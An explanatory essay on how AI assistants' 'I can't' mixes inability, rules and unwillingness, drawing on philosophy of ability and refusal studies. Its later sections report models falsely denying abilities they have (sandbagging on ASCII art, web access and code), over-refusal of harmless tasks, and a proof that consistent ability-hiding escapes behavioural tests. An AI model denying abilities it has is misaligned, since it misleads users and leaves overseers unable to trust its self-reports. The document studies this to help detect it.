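# When AI systems say "I can't": telling inability from refusal

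## What can an assistant mean by "I can't"?

AI assistants often answer a request with "I can't". Sometimes the system lacks the skill or means to do what the user wants, and sometimes it has both but a rule or its training keeps it from acting. Anyone who wants to learn what the system could do has to tell these cases apart. The phrase alone is little help, because English speakers use "can" for ability, for permission and for what the evidence leaves open. Linguists and philosophers had studied the verb for decades before language models began using it.

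Suppose a company runs an AI agent in its office. A manager tells it to send the payroll file to the firm's outside accountant, and the agent replies, "I can't do that." Any of these facts could make the reply true, or at least a natural thing to say:

- The agent's account has no permission to open the payroll folder.
- The agent has no mail tool.
- The folder holds a March file and an April file, and the agent does not know which one the manager means.
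- Company policy forbids sending salary data outside the finance department.
- Nothing stands in the way, and the agent has decided not to send the file.

The manager reads the same four words each time, but each case calls for a different response. If the agent lacks access or a mail program, someone could provide it. If the agent doesn't know which month is meant, the manager could name it. If a policy is in the way, the manager could ask the finance director to waive it. If the agent has decided not to do the task, the manager would have to give it a reason to change its decision.

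A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next. An assistant is a language model that developers have trained further to answer people's requests in conversation. An agent is an assistant that uses tools, such as a file system or a mail program, to carry out a task over several steps. An assistant's further training also teaches it to refuse. Developers show it sample requests with the answers they want, and they reward answers that human raters or other models score highly. When a request is for something harmful, the desired answer is a refusal, so the model learns both to refuse and to use the stock wording of refusals.

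A *refusal* is any case in which the system declines a request, whatever reason it gives. *Inability* is a lack of the skill, information, tools or opportunity required for an action. A refusal with no stated reason, such as "I can't help with that", is a *bare refusal*. The office agent's reply could equally be a bare refusal or a report that the mail tool is missing, and the wording doesn't show which.

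### Physical, epistemic and normative "can"

In its physical sense, "can" refers to what an agent's powers and circumstances allow. The act must be formally possible, meaning that it involves no contradiction and breaks no fixed limit of the system in which it takes place. No agent can name the largest prime number, because there isn't one. The agent also needs skill. The office agent, for example, has to know how to find a file, attach it and address a message. Finally, it needs access, which here means a working mail tool and an account that can open the folder.

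An agent can easily have a skill but lack the access needed to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* illustrates this with two trained tennis players, one standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet, the other miles from any court with neither. The second player still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires that serving be an option right now. Similarly, an agent whose mail tool is down has the general ability to send email but lacks the specific ability.

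The epistemic sense concerns information, and sometimes the agent has too little. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. Her fingers could dial the right digits and the safe is in front of her, so Schwarz concludes that she lacks information, not skill or opportunity. An agent that faces two payroll files and an unclear request is stuck in the same way.

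At other times the speaker knows enough to rule something out. *Epistemic Modals and Conditionals* (von Fintel, 2003) gives the example "The person approaching cannot be Fred", which means that the evidence rules out Fred, not that Fred lacks some ability. This kind of "can't" expresses knowledge, unlike Maisy's, which expresses a lack of it.

Something can be physically possible even when a speaker's knowledge rules it out. *Modality* (Hacquard, 2011) gives an example from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Someone who knows that no hydrangeas grow in the region must deny that hydrangeas might be growing here. But if the soil and climate suit hydrangeas, the same person can truthfully say that hydrangeas can grow here.

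The normative sense concerns what rules, permissions or values allow. Company policy on salary data is a clear case. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000), writing about free will in robots, gives an example that involves values. In his sentence "I cannot go without saying goodbye", the obstacle is that leaving that way would hurt a child's feelings. In deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, "you are not permitted to send it" is equivalent to "you are obligated not to send it", as the textbook *Logic 2* sets out.

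### "Can't" and "won't"

A decision not to act fits none of these senses of "I can't". People say "I can't come on Friday" about parties they would rather skip, and listeners accept it as politeness, but it is literally false if the speaker is free that evening, has the bus fare and has no obligation to stay home.

McCarthy wanted robots that could represent "I can, but I won't", and he gave the phrase an exact meaning for machines. He modeled the world as a set of connected machines that send each other signals. To determine what one machine can bring about, he imagined cutting its outgoing wires and supplying the signals by hand. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of those signals leads to it, even if the machine would actually have sent different ones.

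In his worked example, all the machines start in state 0, and the second machine's state never goes down. The first machine's rule makes it send a 2, which moves the second machine to state 2. If it had sent a 1, the second machine would have moved to state 1. So the first machine can put the second into state 1 but won't. A third machine can't, because the first machine's signal moves the second past state 1 whatever the third sends.

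The same operation works on the office agent. Replace its outputs with tool calls that someone types in by hand. If some sequence of calls gets the file to the accountant, the agent can send the file in McCarthy's sense, even if its training makes it all but certain to output something else. (Whether training that shuts out those calls amounts to an inability of its own is a harder question.)

Inferring "can't" from "won't" is an old mistake in philosophy. Garrett (2026), in a *Special Issue on David Lewis's "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, gives the example of a garden gate that stood open all day while a man strolled past it. Nobody closed the gate, but it doesn't follow that the man was unable to close it. Similarly, a log showing that the agent never sent the file is not, by itself, evidence that the agent couldn't send it.

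The log also doesn't show whether the assistant failed to send the file or refrained from sending it, a distinction Willer draws in *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*. A person can try to hit a dartboard and fail, but refraining from hitting it requires an intention that leads them to do something incompatible with hitting it.

The senses also support different predictions. Willer notes that "Mary cannot hit the bullseye, but she might" sounds strange, so saying that someone is unable to do something seems to imply that they won't. Saying that it is prohibited doesn't imply this. As Kaufmann (2026) observes in *Priority modality*, a survey of how linguists treat obligation, goals and desires, what the rules require need not happen. If the agent says "I can't" and means that it has no mail tool, the file will stay where it is until someone installs one. If it means that the policy forbids sending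 the file, the agent could still send it.

### Kratzer's account

Kratzer argued that this variety cannot be explained by treating "can" as several English words with the same spelling. Hacquard retells the argument with "John may watch TV". The sentence can report permission from John's father or mother, or under the rules of a dormitory or prison. It can also mean that, for all anyone knows, John is a TV watcher. If each meaning needed its own word, a dictionary would have to list a separate "may" for every rule-giver. French *pouvoir*, Italian *potere* and words in many other languages have the same range of meanings, which would be an unlikely coincidence if each meaning belonged to a separate word.

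In *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, Kratzer (1977) gave "can" a single but incomplete meaning. "Can p" is true when p is compatible with a set of background facts or rules, and the context supplies the set. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare quote her later summary that such verbs "just need a piece of information provided by the context of use".

The formal version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A proposition is true in some worlds and false in others. Let *w* be the actual world and let *f* be the background, which assigns to *w* a set of propositions *f(w)*. The worlds in which every one of those propositions is true make up the set ⋂f(w). Then, in the form that Hacquard adapts from Kratzer's later work:

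"can p" is true at w, relative to f ⇔ ∃w′ ∈ ⋂f(w) : p(w′) = 1

"Can p" is true when p is true in at least one possible world that fits the whole background, and "can't p" is true when there is no such world.

For the payroll request, let p be "the agent sends the payroll file to the accountant this morning". Suppose there is one payroll file, and it is in its folder. The agent's account can open the folder, the mail tool works, and the agent knows how to use both. Company policy requires salary data to stay inside the finance department. But the agent last checked the folder an hour ago, before anyone had saved the file, and the directory listing it loaded then shows the folder empty.

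| Background | What it holds fixed | Is there a world left in which the agent sends the file? | "I can't send it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's information | The payroll folder is empty; no copy exists elsewhere; nobody sends a file that does not exist | No | True |
| Tools, access and skill | The file is in the folder; the account opens it; the mail tool works; the agent knows how to use both | Yes | False |
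| Company policy | No salary data leaves the finance department; the payroll file contains salary data; the accountant works outside the department | No | True |

The facts about the office are the same in every row. The first row is the epistemic reading, which everyday English would more naturally express as "The payroll file can't be going out this morning". The formula allows its background to be out of date, as it is here. Hacquard distinguishes backgrounds of knowledge, which always include the actual world among the possibilities, from backgrounds of belief, which may exclude it. If the agent had been talking about its tools and access, the same words would have been false, though an honest mistake.

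The policy row needs careful wording because a real policy would be written as "staff *must not* send salary data", and "must" is one of the words the theory is meant to explain. Kaufmann therefore holds that, at least in the basic cases, the background has to list what happens when everyone complies ("no salary data leaves the department"). She grants that actual legal texts are rarely written that way, so anyone applying the theory has to rephrase them.

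David Lewis had made the central point about ability a year earlier, in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), where he compares himself with an ape. The ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system don't allow it. Lewis can, because his do. But he also can't speak Finnish, because he has never learned it, so he warns the reader not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter.

Both statements about Lewis are true. His speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about his anatomy, but not with those facts plus his lack of training. Adding facts can only remove possibilities, so "can" may well be true of a person relative to a few facts and false relative to more. Lewis adds that switching to "able", "capacity" or "power" does not help, since none of these words comes with a fixed set of facts either. An evaluator who asks an agent whether it is "capable" of sending the file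 therefore faces the same ambiguity.

### Where compatibility is too weak

Garrett raises quick objections to Lewis. Speaking Finnish is *logically* compatible with never having learned it. It is also compatible with Trump's being President, but nobody would conclude that Garrett can speak Finnish relative to that fact.

The first objection is fairly easy to answer. The background has to include general truths about how the world works, such as that nobody speaks a language without learning it. In the table, the clause "nobody sends a file that does not exist" is one of these truths. The other objection is more fundamental, because it shows that the background facts have to be relevant, and the formula does not specify which facts are.

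Skill is harder for the formula to handle. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) imagine Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. The formula makes her claim true because nothing about her arm or the dart rules out a bullseye. The three philosophers think her claim is not clearly true, and most listeners would surely agree. Susie is right if she means roughly "it can happen that I hit the bullseye", but people who ask about ability want to know more than that. The same doubt applies to an office agent that finds the correct mail command once in a hundred runs. Some philosophers, including these three, also consider what an agent would do if it tried.

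The formula also has trouble with missing information. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the folder with a March file and an April file, the manager means April. The agent's tools and skill allow it to send the April file. Sending that file is also compatible with the agent's information, since for all the agent knows, April is the one it will send. "I can send the file you mean" is therefore true on either background, yet "I can't, I don't know which one you mean" is a perfectly good reply.

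Schwarz answers that ability claims have two readings. Maisy can open the safe *effectively*, because she can dial the digits that open it. She can't open it *transparently*, because she can't do it simply by deciding to open the safe. Schwarz keeps the formula but lets context change which events count as opening the safe. When context rules out accidental openings, Maisy opens it in none of the remaining worlds. In McCarthy's matching case, a man cannot dial the President's private number because he does not know it, though he could dial the same digits if someone read them out.

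The payroll agent, then, can send the right file effectively but not transparently. The distinction matters in practice because the agent's inability ends as soon as the manager says "April", and if the agent picked a file at random, it would have an even chance of doing what it had just said it couldn't.

### Why a rule usually supposes that the act is possible

The table put policy and facts into a single background. Kratzer later separated them, and Hacquard explains why with an example. John has killed someone, and the law says he must go to jail. If "must" covered only worlds in which everyone obeys the law, John would have killed no one in any of them, and there would be no crime to jail him for. We therefore have to keep only the worlds that match the facts, including the killing, and then rank those by how well they follow the law.

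In the revised account *f* supplies the relevant facts and a further background *g* supplies the rules. One world ranks at least as high as another if it satisfies every rule that the other satisfies. On the usual simplifying assumption that some worlds come out on top:

"can p" is true at w, relative to f and g ⇔ ∃w′ ∈ Best(⋂f(w), g(w)) : p(w′) = 1

Here Best picks out the highest-ranked worlds that the facts allow. For the payroll file, *f* contains the facts about tools, access and skill. Those facts allow some worlds in which the assistant sends the file to the accountant and some in which it doesn't. The policy ranks the second group higher, so the assistant doesn't send the file in any of the best worlds, and the normative "I can't" is true.

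If the agent has no mail tool, and we count that among the facts, then the file stays put in every remaining world and the ranking makes no difference. "I can't" is still true, but not because of the policy. This is why a listener who hears "I can't, it's against policy" normally assumes that the agent could otherwise send the file. If sending it were impossible anyway, there would be no point in citing the rule.

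The principle that "ought" implies "can" does not by itself show that an agent forbidden to send a file is able to send it. The agent ought not to send the file, so the principle implies only that it can *refrain*. A listener who infers that the agent could also send the file is assuming that the speaker had a reason to mention the rule.

When an agent says that something is "against policy", that is decent evidence that it is able to do it. The evidence is weaker when the wording looks like boilerplate, because a company might give the same list of prohibitions to all its agents. If the list prohibits sending mail, an agent with no mail tool could quote that rule even though it couldn't send mail anyway.

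Separating rules from facts also helps when instructions clash. The manager has ordered the agent to send the file, but policy forbids it. If both demands go into a single background, no world satisfies them, so "I can't send it" is true and, absurdly, so is "I can't leave it unsent". With separate backgrounds for facts and rules, the worlds in which the agent obeys the manager and those in which it obeys the policy tie for best, so either course is permissible. Most companies would want the answer to be that the agent can't send the file. That requires the context to establish that policy outranks a manager's request, and a bare "I can't" doesn't convey that ranking either.

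### What the listener has to supply

A speaker can state the background with a phrase such as "in view of company policy" or "with the tools I have". Speakers usually leave it out because the situation makes it clear. A lifeguard who shouts "You can't swim here!" means that swimming there isn't allowed, however well someone swims.

The need to guess comes partly from English. Kaufmann reports that in St'át'imcets, a Salish language, the modal word shows whether the speaker is talking about evidence or rules, but not whether the claim is about possibility or necessity. Japanese and Korean tend to mark both. Listeners in these languages learn from the words some of what English listeners have to work out from context.

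When a human colleague says "I can't", the setting usually makes the meaning clear. The manager would know whether the payroll clerk has a key to the cabinet, has read the policy or is in a bad mood. With the agent, the manager may not know which tools someone has connected, what instructions the developer or the employer has given it, or which requests it has been trained to turn down. These facts would identify the background against which to understand "I can't", but they are often not visible in the chat window.

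Leaving the background facts open can look like giving up on the question. Garrett quotes a complaint like this from the philosopher James Van Cleve, whose example is a man threatened by a crocodile. If the man can escape relative to some facts but not others, and no set of facts is better than another, then there is no answer to whether he can escape.

But what he needs to know determines which facts matter, namely how far it is to the bank and how fast he and the crocodile can run. An overseer, meaning anyone who examines a system to learn what it can do or is likely to do, is in a similar position. If the overseer is worried that the payroll file might be leaked, the facts to hold fixed are the agent's skill, tools and access, because those determine what could happen if the policy failed to restrain it.

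## Why do assistants say "I can't" about things they could do, and how often?

Language models learn from text written by people, who often say "I can't" about things they could do. Developers have strengthened the habit by rewarding stock refusals. Assistants very commonly say "I can't help with that", which is usually ambiguous rather than false. False statements about ability seem rarer, but few researchers have looked for them.

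### Why people plead inability

Turning down a request is awkward because it threatens what the sociologist Erving Goffman called "face", the self-image that people try to keep up in company. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1987) divided face into two wants, to be valued by others and to act without interference. A refusal threatens both, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how language models refuse. It disappoints the person who asked and blocks their plans.

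People who refuse a request tend to give a reason, and that reason affects who gets the blame. Li and colleagues draw this idea from the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman (1968) and the psychologist Bernard Weiner. "That would be wrong" puts the blame on the person who asked, "My boss won't let me" puts it on the boss, and "I'm not able to" puts the cause in the speaker.

Saying "I can't" places the cause in the speaker, but listeners also care whether the speaker could have done anything about it. Weiner found that "I didn't want to go" tends to make people angry, while "I could not come because of my broken legs" doesn't. Both reasons lie in the speaker, but the speaker has no control over broken legs. Pleading inability therefore lets the speaker decline without criticizing the person who asked, and with little risk of angering them.

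In *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, Fang and Zhao (2026) measured how common such excuses are. They asked 100 Chinese university students to write replies to eight imagined requests, such as a friend asking for a loan or an employer asking for overtime. Of the 777 explanations in the replies, 63.7% cited something outside the writer's control, and 19% cited the writer's own choice or priorities. The rest, such as "I'm busy", were too vague to classify.

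In one scenario, a classmate asks to borrow lecture notes. One student wrote that she needed the notes herself that day, another that hers were incomplete, and a third that the teacher hadn't covered anything important. The situation was imaginary, so the count shows which excuses these students found acceptable, but not how often people's excuses are true.

The students also adjusted their excuses to the listener. Among the 63 who gave a reason in every scenario, Fang and Zhao counted 42 appeals to the speaker's own choice in refusals to strangers and neighbors, but only 7 in refusals to an employer. People seem to avoid saying "I don't want to" to someone who has power over them. An assistant talking to a customer is in a similar position, although the students' answers can't support that comparison.

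In English, "I can't" is such a conventional way to refuse that linguists classify it as a plain "no". CARLA, a language research center at the University of Minnesota, gives the example of a boss who asks an employee to stay until nine in the evening. The employee would like to but "can't", apologizes, and mentions having plans. Nothing physically prevents the employee from staying, and the boss understands this. CARLA labels "I can't" a direct refusal, following a scheme that Leslie Beebe and colleagues published in 1990. Elsewhere CARLA lists the phrase under statements of "negative willingness", which puts it in the same category as "I don't want to".

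### How models learn the phrase

A base model is a language model not yet trained to act as an assistant. If refusals came only from assistant training, a base model should answer harmful requests or ramble, but not refuse. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs refuse too* by giving each of three base models 100 harmful requests, laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the versions with assistant training.

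Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT, so they might have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained on web text that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, without the moralizing of its assistant version. When the researchers boosted the internal activity that goes with refusing, LLaMA 1 often gave what they call an "incompetent refusal", in which it claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to carry it out.

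A follow-up test on another base model, Pythia 12B, gave a similar result. The model refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the speakers. It refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, and some of these refusals again gave incompetence as the reason.

These are weak models, and LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the question, so some of its claims of inability may have been true. Kissane and colleagues also counted refusals only roughly, by looking for opening phrases such as "I cannot". Still, the result suggests that a model can learn from human text alone that assistants turn people down, and that claiming inability is one way to do it.

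Assistant training makes the phrase far more regular. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method developed at OpenAI that shows how this can happen. The method scores a model's reply *c* to a request *p* in two parts:

total reward(*p*, *c*) = helpfulness reward(*p*, *c*) + Σ *wᵢ* *φᵢ*(*p*, *c*)

The first part comes from a model that predicts how helpful people would find the reply. In the second part, each *φᵢ* is a feature of the reply, such as the probability that it contains an apology, estimated by another language model. Each *wᵢ* is the weight given to that feature.

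For requests such as those for criminal advice, the rules call for a "hard refusal". Ideally, it contains a brief apology and a "statement of inability", such as the researchers' example, "I can't help with that." Replies that scold the user rank lower, and replies that contain the forbidden content rank lowest.

None of this depends on whether the model can comply, and the method assumes that some model can. To set the weights, the researchers have a language model write several replies of varying quality to each forbidden request. In their example, the set includes one perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and one reply that provides the forbidden content. The perfect refusal therefore states an inability to provide what another reply in the same set provides.

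The researchers chose this wording because they understandably wanted refusals that don't judge the user, and "I can't" is the standard way people do that. The old politeness convention thus enters the model a second time, through the rules that developers write.

Training on refusals can also teach a model to turn down safe requests that resemble harmful ones. A typical example is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the model replies "I can't", the statement isn't true in either the physical or the normative sense, because the model has the skill to answer and no sensible policy forbids it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) looks for ways to reduce these false refusals. It splits the refusals in training data into the statement ("I can't help with that") and its rationale, and compares models trained on different parts.

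### Sorting refusals into "cannot" and "should not"

To count these cases, someone has to sort refusals by reason, which the simplest tools for detecting refusals don't do. For instance, the scoring method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counts any reply as a refusal if it contains one of twelve phrases, including "I can't", "I am unable to" and "I'm sorry". It would count an office agent as refusing if the agent truthfully said "I can't send email" because it had no mail tool.

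von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, made an early attempt to do better. They collected refusals from public datasets of the kind that developers use to train assistants, with more than half coming from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Then they drew up 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" covers matters such as illegal acts, privacy and sexual content. "Cannot" covers missing skills, missing information, and formats that a model can't handle, such as images for a model that only writes text.

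The headings distinguish norms from limits, but the definitions under them blur the distinction. For example, a refusal on legal grounds is defined as one "due to the model not being able to carry out the instruction" because doing so would be illegal. The definitions for sexual content and for developers' instructions use the same wording. In one sample refusal, a user asks for rap lyrics with a swear word in every line, and the assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't say that word," although a text model can produce any word in its vocabulary. Even researchers who set out to separate "cannot" from "should not" write this way, so it is not surprising that models do too.

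Von Recum and colleagues had hoped for mutually exclusive categories, but they let each refusal carry several labels because more than one reason can apply. Suppose a user asks a text-only assistant for a graphic image. The assistant can't make images, and its rules would forbid this one anyway, so picking one reason would be arbitrary. The researchers point out that someone can construct a mixed case like this for almost any set of categories.

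The researchers collected 8,650 labeled refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a label for each, and one of eight people checked it. About 72% of the refusals received one label, 25.5% received two, and very few received more. The researchers warn that these figures may understate how often reasons overlap, because GPT-4o proposed one label at a time and the checkers' progress depended on how many refusals they finished.

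For a harder test, four people independently labeled 501 of these refusals without seeing any earlier labels. All four agreed on exactly one category in 27% of cases. In about 10% of cases they came up with four or more different categories between them. To summarize such results, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed, *Dₒ*, with the disagreement expected by chance, *Dₑ*:

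α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Between each person's labels and the majority's, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.61, which is only moderate. Language models did no better. The best, Mistral Large, chose the majority's label 52% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Labelers disagreed partly because the researchers had picked unusual refusals on purpose, and ordinary ones would probably cause less disagreement. They also disagreed because many assistants gave no reason for refusing. When the reply is just "Sorry, I can't help with that", the labeler has to guess the reason from the request. A request for help with shoplifting then gets the label "illegal", whatever actually caused the model to refuse, so the labels for unexplained refusals mostly describe the requests.

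### The reasons that newer models give

Li and colleagues avoided the guessing by making "no reason given" a separate category. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models and also ran four of those models in a reasoning mode, where the model works through the problem before answering. Counting each reasoning mode as a separate system, this produced 3,200 replies from 16 systems. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation.

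The systems complied fully or partly 21% of the time. In 2% of cases a filter blocked the exchange before the model could reply, and in 77% the model replied but didn't do what the user asked. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the reasons given in those 2,461 replies. About 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and about 1% cited a lack of ability.

The averages hide a large difference between models:

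| Model | Refusals | No reason | Ethics | Policy | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 145 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 140 | 38 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 154 | 105 | 28 | 19 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 169 | 2 | 150 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 110 | 5 | 82 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 16 | 152 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 7 | 157 | 6 | 1 |
| All 16 systems | 2,461 | 567 | 1,727 | 148 | 19 |

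The first three models, the oldest in the main group, account for more than two thirds of all bare refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and most of these used the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." This is an apology followed by a statement of inability, as in the hard refusals of Mu and colleagues, but the resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI trained GPT-4o with their method. Without the three older models, bare refusals fall to 9% of the total and ethical reasons rise to 84%.

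Whether a model gives reasons for refusing doesn't depend only on how new it is. Li and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 3, a model from early 2024, as a supplement to the main group, and its refusals were already full of moral judgments. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 may reflect a decision at OpenAI more than a general trend. Reasoning mode had no consistent effect. It halved the share of bare refusals in one Qwen model and raised it in GPT-5.3.

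The 1% figure is based on the reasons refusals gave, not on whether they contained "I can't" or similar words. Li and colleagues treated "I cannot fulfill this request" as giving no reason. Many of the refusals that gave an ethical reason also contain "can't" or "cannot", including one of their examples, "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone." Claude Sonnet 3.7, asked how to injure someone with a knife, replied that it "cannot and will not" give instructions, which expresses both inability and unwillingness. Claude Opus 4.6 answered another request with "I'm not going to help with this", which expresses only unwillingness.

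The 19 replies that pleaded inability fall into a category that includes missing tools, missing knowledge and the lack of a body or feelings. Some of those claims could well be true. The count is also rough. GPT-5.5 agreed with human labelers on the reason in 72 of 77 test cases, but an error rate of 6% could easily distort a category that makes up less than 1% of the total.

Agreement between people was much better here than in the study by von Recum and colleagues. Two of the researchers independently labeled the reasons in 77 refusals and never disagreed. They had only four categories, and when a refusal gave more than one reason, their rule was to label the one closest to the words of refusal. This makes the labels consistent but drops the other reasons. If an assistant can't make images and also isn't allowed to make the one requested, its refusal would be counted under whichever reason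 it mentioned closest to "I can't".

### What harmful prompts leave out

A safety filter had marked every prompt in this study as unsafe. An assistant can decline such requests on ethical grounds, so it has little need for an excuse. Similarly, people may invent a prior engagement to avoid a dull party, but they don't need one to refuse to join a burglary.

Harmful prompts also give a model few occasions to admit that it doesn't know something. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a coding agent sorted 20 refusals from a benchmark by whether they rested on moral grounds or on a lack of knowledge, and all 20 rested on moral grounds. A benchmark like this can measure how models refuse on principle, but not how they behave when a task is tedious, embarrassing or slightly unpleasant.

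GPT-4o never claimed inability in the harmful-prompt test, but it did when given a harmless, boring task. In *The refusal problem in large language models*, Goedecke describes asking it for the number of letters in the French name of every number from 0 to 1,000. GPT-4o said this was too much output, or offered a few representative cases instead. Yet it handled ten or twenty numbers without trouble, and it would complete the whole list in blocks of twenty if the user kept typing "continue".

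Goedecke concludes that the model could do the task but wouldn't. One could object that writing a thousand lines in one reply is a different task from writing twenty lines fifty times, since a model might lose track or reach a length limit. He replies that typing "continue" doesn't help the model reason, and that models write equally long stretches of ordinary prose. His reply is fair but doesn't rule out a limit on the length of a single response.

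He suggests that training data may contain few examples of long, repetitive output, and that human raters may have marked such output down. His favorite explanation is that the model is playing the part of a person, and a person asked to count to a thousand would also find an excuse. This is one programmer's experience with one model, and he expected developers to fix the problem quickly. But it shows an assistant claiming inability when it had no ethical reason to refuse.

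### When a model denies an ability it has

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a February 2025 post about Claude models from the previous year. It calls the behavior "sandbagging", or intentionally downplaying or denying one's abilities. Its main example is ASCII art, pictures made of keyboard characters.

The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it was "physically" able to draw a given thing in ASCII. They told it to set morality aside and said it didn't have to draw anything. They then repeated the question with different things to draw.

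The model said it could draw a cat, a mango or a person skiing in ASCII characters, and sometimes it drew the picture. When the subject was a bomb, tear gas or a person bullying another person, it said it did not have the capability to draw ASCII pictures at all. It also said it could draw a cute puppy with its tongue out, but not a "demonic half-starved zombie puppy".

The researchers tested pairs like this, each with one pleasant subject and one unpleasant one. In about three quarters of the pairs, the model said it could do the task when the subject was pleasant but couldn't when it was unpleasant. They found no pair where the reverse happened.

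A text model might well be confused about whether it can "physically" draw, and Claude 3 Sonnet clearly was. When asked about "two friends", it said that it could generate ASCII art and, in the next sentence, that it could not create images in any way. But confusion alone should have produced some reversals, with the model saying yes to the bomb and no to the cat. There were none, so the subject of the picture must have influenced the answer. The researchers suggest that the word "physically" made the model unsure, and that its attitude to the subject then decided the answer.

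The denials were false because they were about making ASCII art at all, and the model had drawn a cat. A recognizable bomb may be harder to draw than a cat, but the denials weren't about skill at drawing bombs.

In a second test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had no internet access and was asked to search GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects on a given subject. For "delicious fish" it listed projects anyway, perhaps from memory, but for "rotten fish" it apologized and said it could not search GitHub in real time. It also listed projects when the subject was "robins singing" and apologized when it was "robins fighting". Again, the model treated both subjects the same way in some pairs, but it never listed projects for the unpleasant subject while apologizing for the pleasant one.

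Here the refusals were true and the helpful answers were questionable. The meaning of "search" changed with the subject. Recalling some projects counted as searching when the subject was pleasant, but only a live search counted when it was unpleasant. This fits Schwarz's account of ability well, in which what counts as opening a safe depends on context. A speaker who is free to choose what counts as doing something can nearly always find a sense in which "I can't" is true.

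The third case is an anecdote from one of the researchers, who had spent hours testing an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. In session after session, the model had edited spreadsheets and browsed Wikipedia. But when asked in a new session to find photos of the researcher on the web, it replied that it couldn't access the internet. The researcher asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox. The model offered to demonstrate, then clicked on the text editor next to the Firefox icon. In other sessions, it had clicked the right icon every time or almost every time.

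A single wrong click could be an accident. The model also may not have known at first that this computer was online, because a new session has no memory of earlier ones. Only repeated trials, with equal numbers of pleasant and awkward searches, could show whether the subject of the search made the difference.

Anthropic's researchers picked the examples by hand, and they make no strong claim about how often Claude models behave this way or why. They describe their comparisons with human behavior as purely illustrative. They also report that the next generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not deny its ability to draw ASCII art, which was their main example.

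### Ambiguous wording and false denial

These cases differ from the ordinary "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request," which can be true in the normative sense even when it is false in the physical one. The question to Claude 3 Sonnet explicitly set morality aside and asked about the physical sense, so its reply, "I do not have the capability," can only be a claim about capability, and it is wrong.

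A *false denial of ability* is a system's statement that it lacks an ability it has. Such a statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and a model can be mistaken about its own abilities.

| Reply | The facts | What kind of "I can't" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o can't assist with a harmful request | It probably has the skill for many such requests; its training discourages them | Ambiguous: true of the rules, often false of the skill |
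| Claude 3 Sonnet has no capability to make ASCII art | It draws an ASCII cat | False denial |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku can't search GitHub in real time | It has no internet access, but lists projects for other subjects | True, on a narrow reading of "search" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't access the internet | It can open Firefox and has browsed in other sessions | False denial, possibly an honest mistake |

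The instructions Li and colleagues gave their automatic judge include another false denial. A user asked Zephyr 7B, a small open model, for code that disguises a Trojan horse as a legitimate app. The model answered that it was "not capable of writing code", then outlined in general terms how a malicious developer would proceed. Zephyr may have lacked the skill to write a working Trojan horse, but models of this kind routinely write simple code, so its claim that it couldn't write code at all was false.

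Both here and in the ASCII art example, the model denied having a whole skill when it only needed to refuse a harmful use of it. Claude 3 Sonnet could have said that it would rather not draw a bomb, and Zephyr could have said that it doesn't write malware. Their denials are easy to disprove, because any harmless use of the skill is a counterexample.

A more consistent system would be much harder to catch in a false denial. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contains a proof of this for a simple ability, telling two things apart. A suitable test will expose an agent that claims this ability but lacks it. If an agent has the ability but denies it, it can treat the two things as identical on every test, as an agent without the ability would, and no test of its behavior will prove the denial false. The same reasoning seems to apply to drawing, though drawing is a more complicated ability. Claude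 3 Sonnet's denial was shown to be false because it drew the cat. If it had declined to draw anything, the researchers would have had no evidence of this from its behavior.

Any count of false denials will miss the consistent ones, and so far hardly any counts exist. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, a 2026 study of 115 models, comes closest in scale. It tests whether models claim to have no preferences or experiences while producing output that implies both. This is a similar mismatch between what a model says about itself and what it does, but it concerns inner states. Anyone can check whether a model can draw a cat by asking it to draw one, but there is no comparable check for whether it has experiences.

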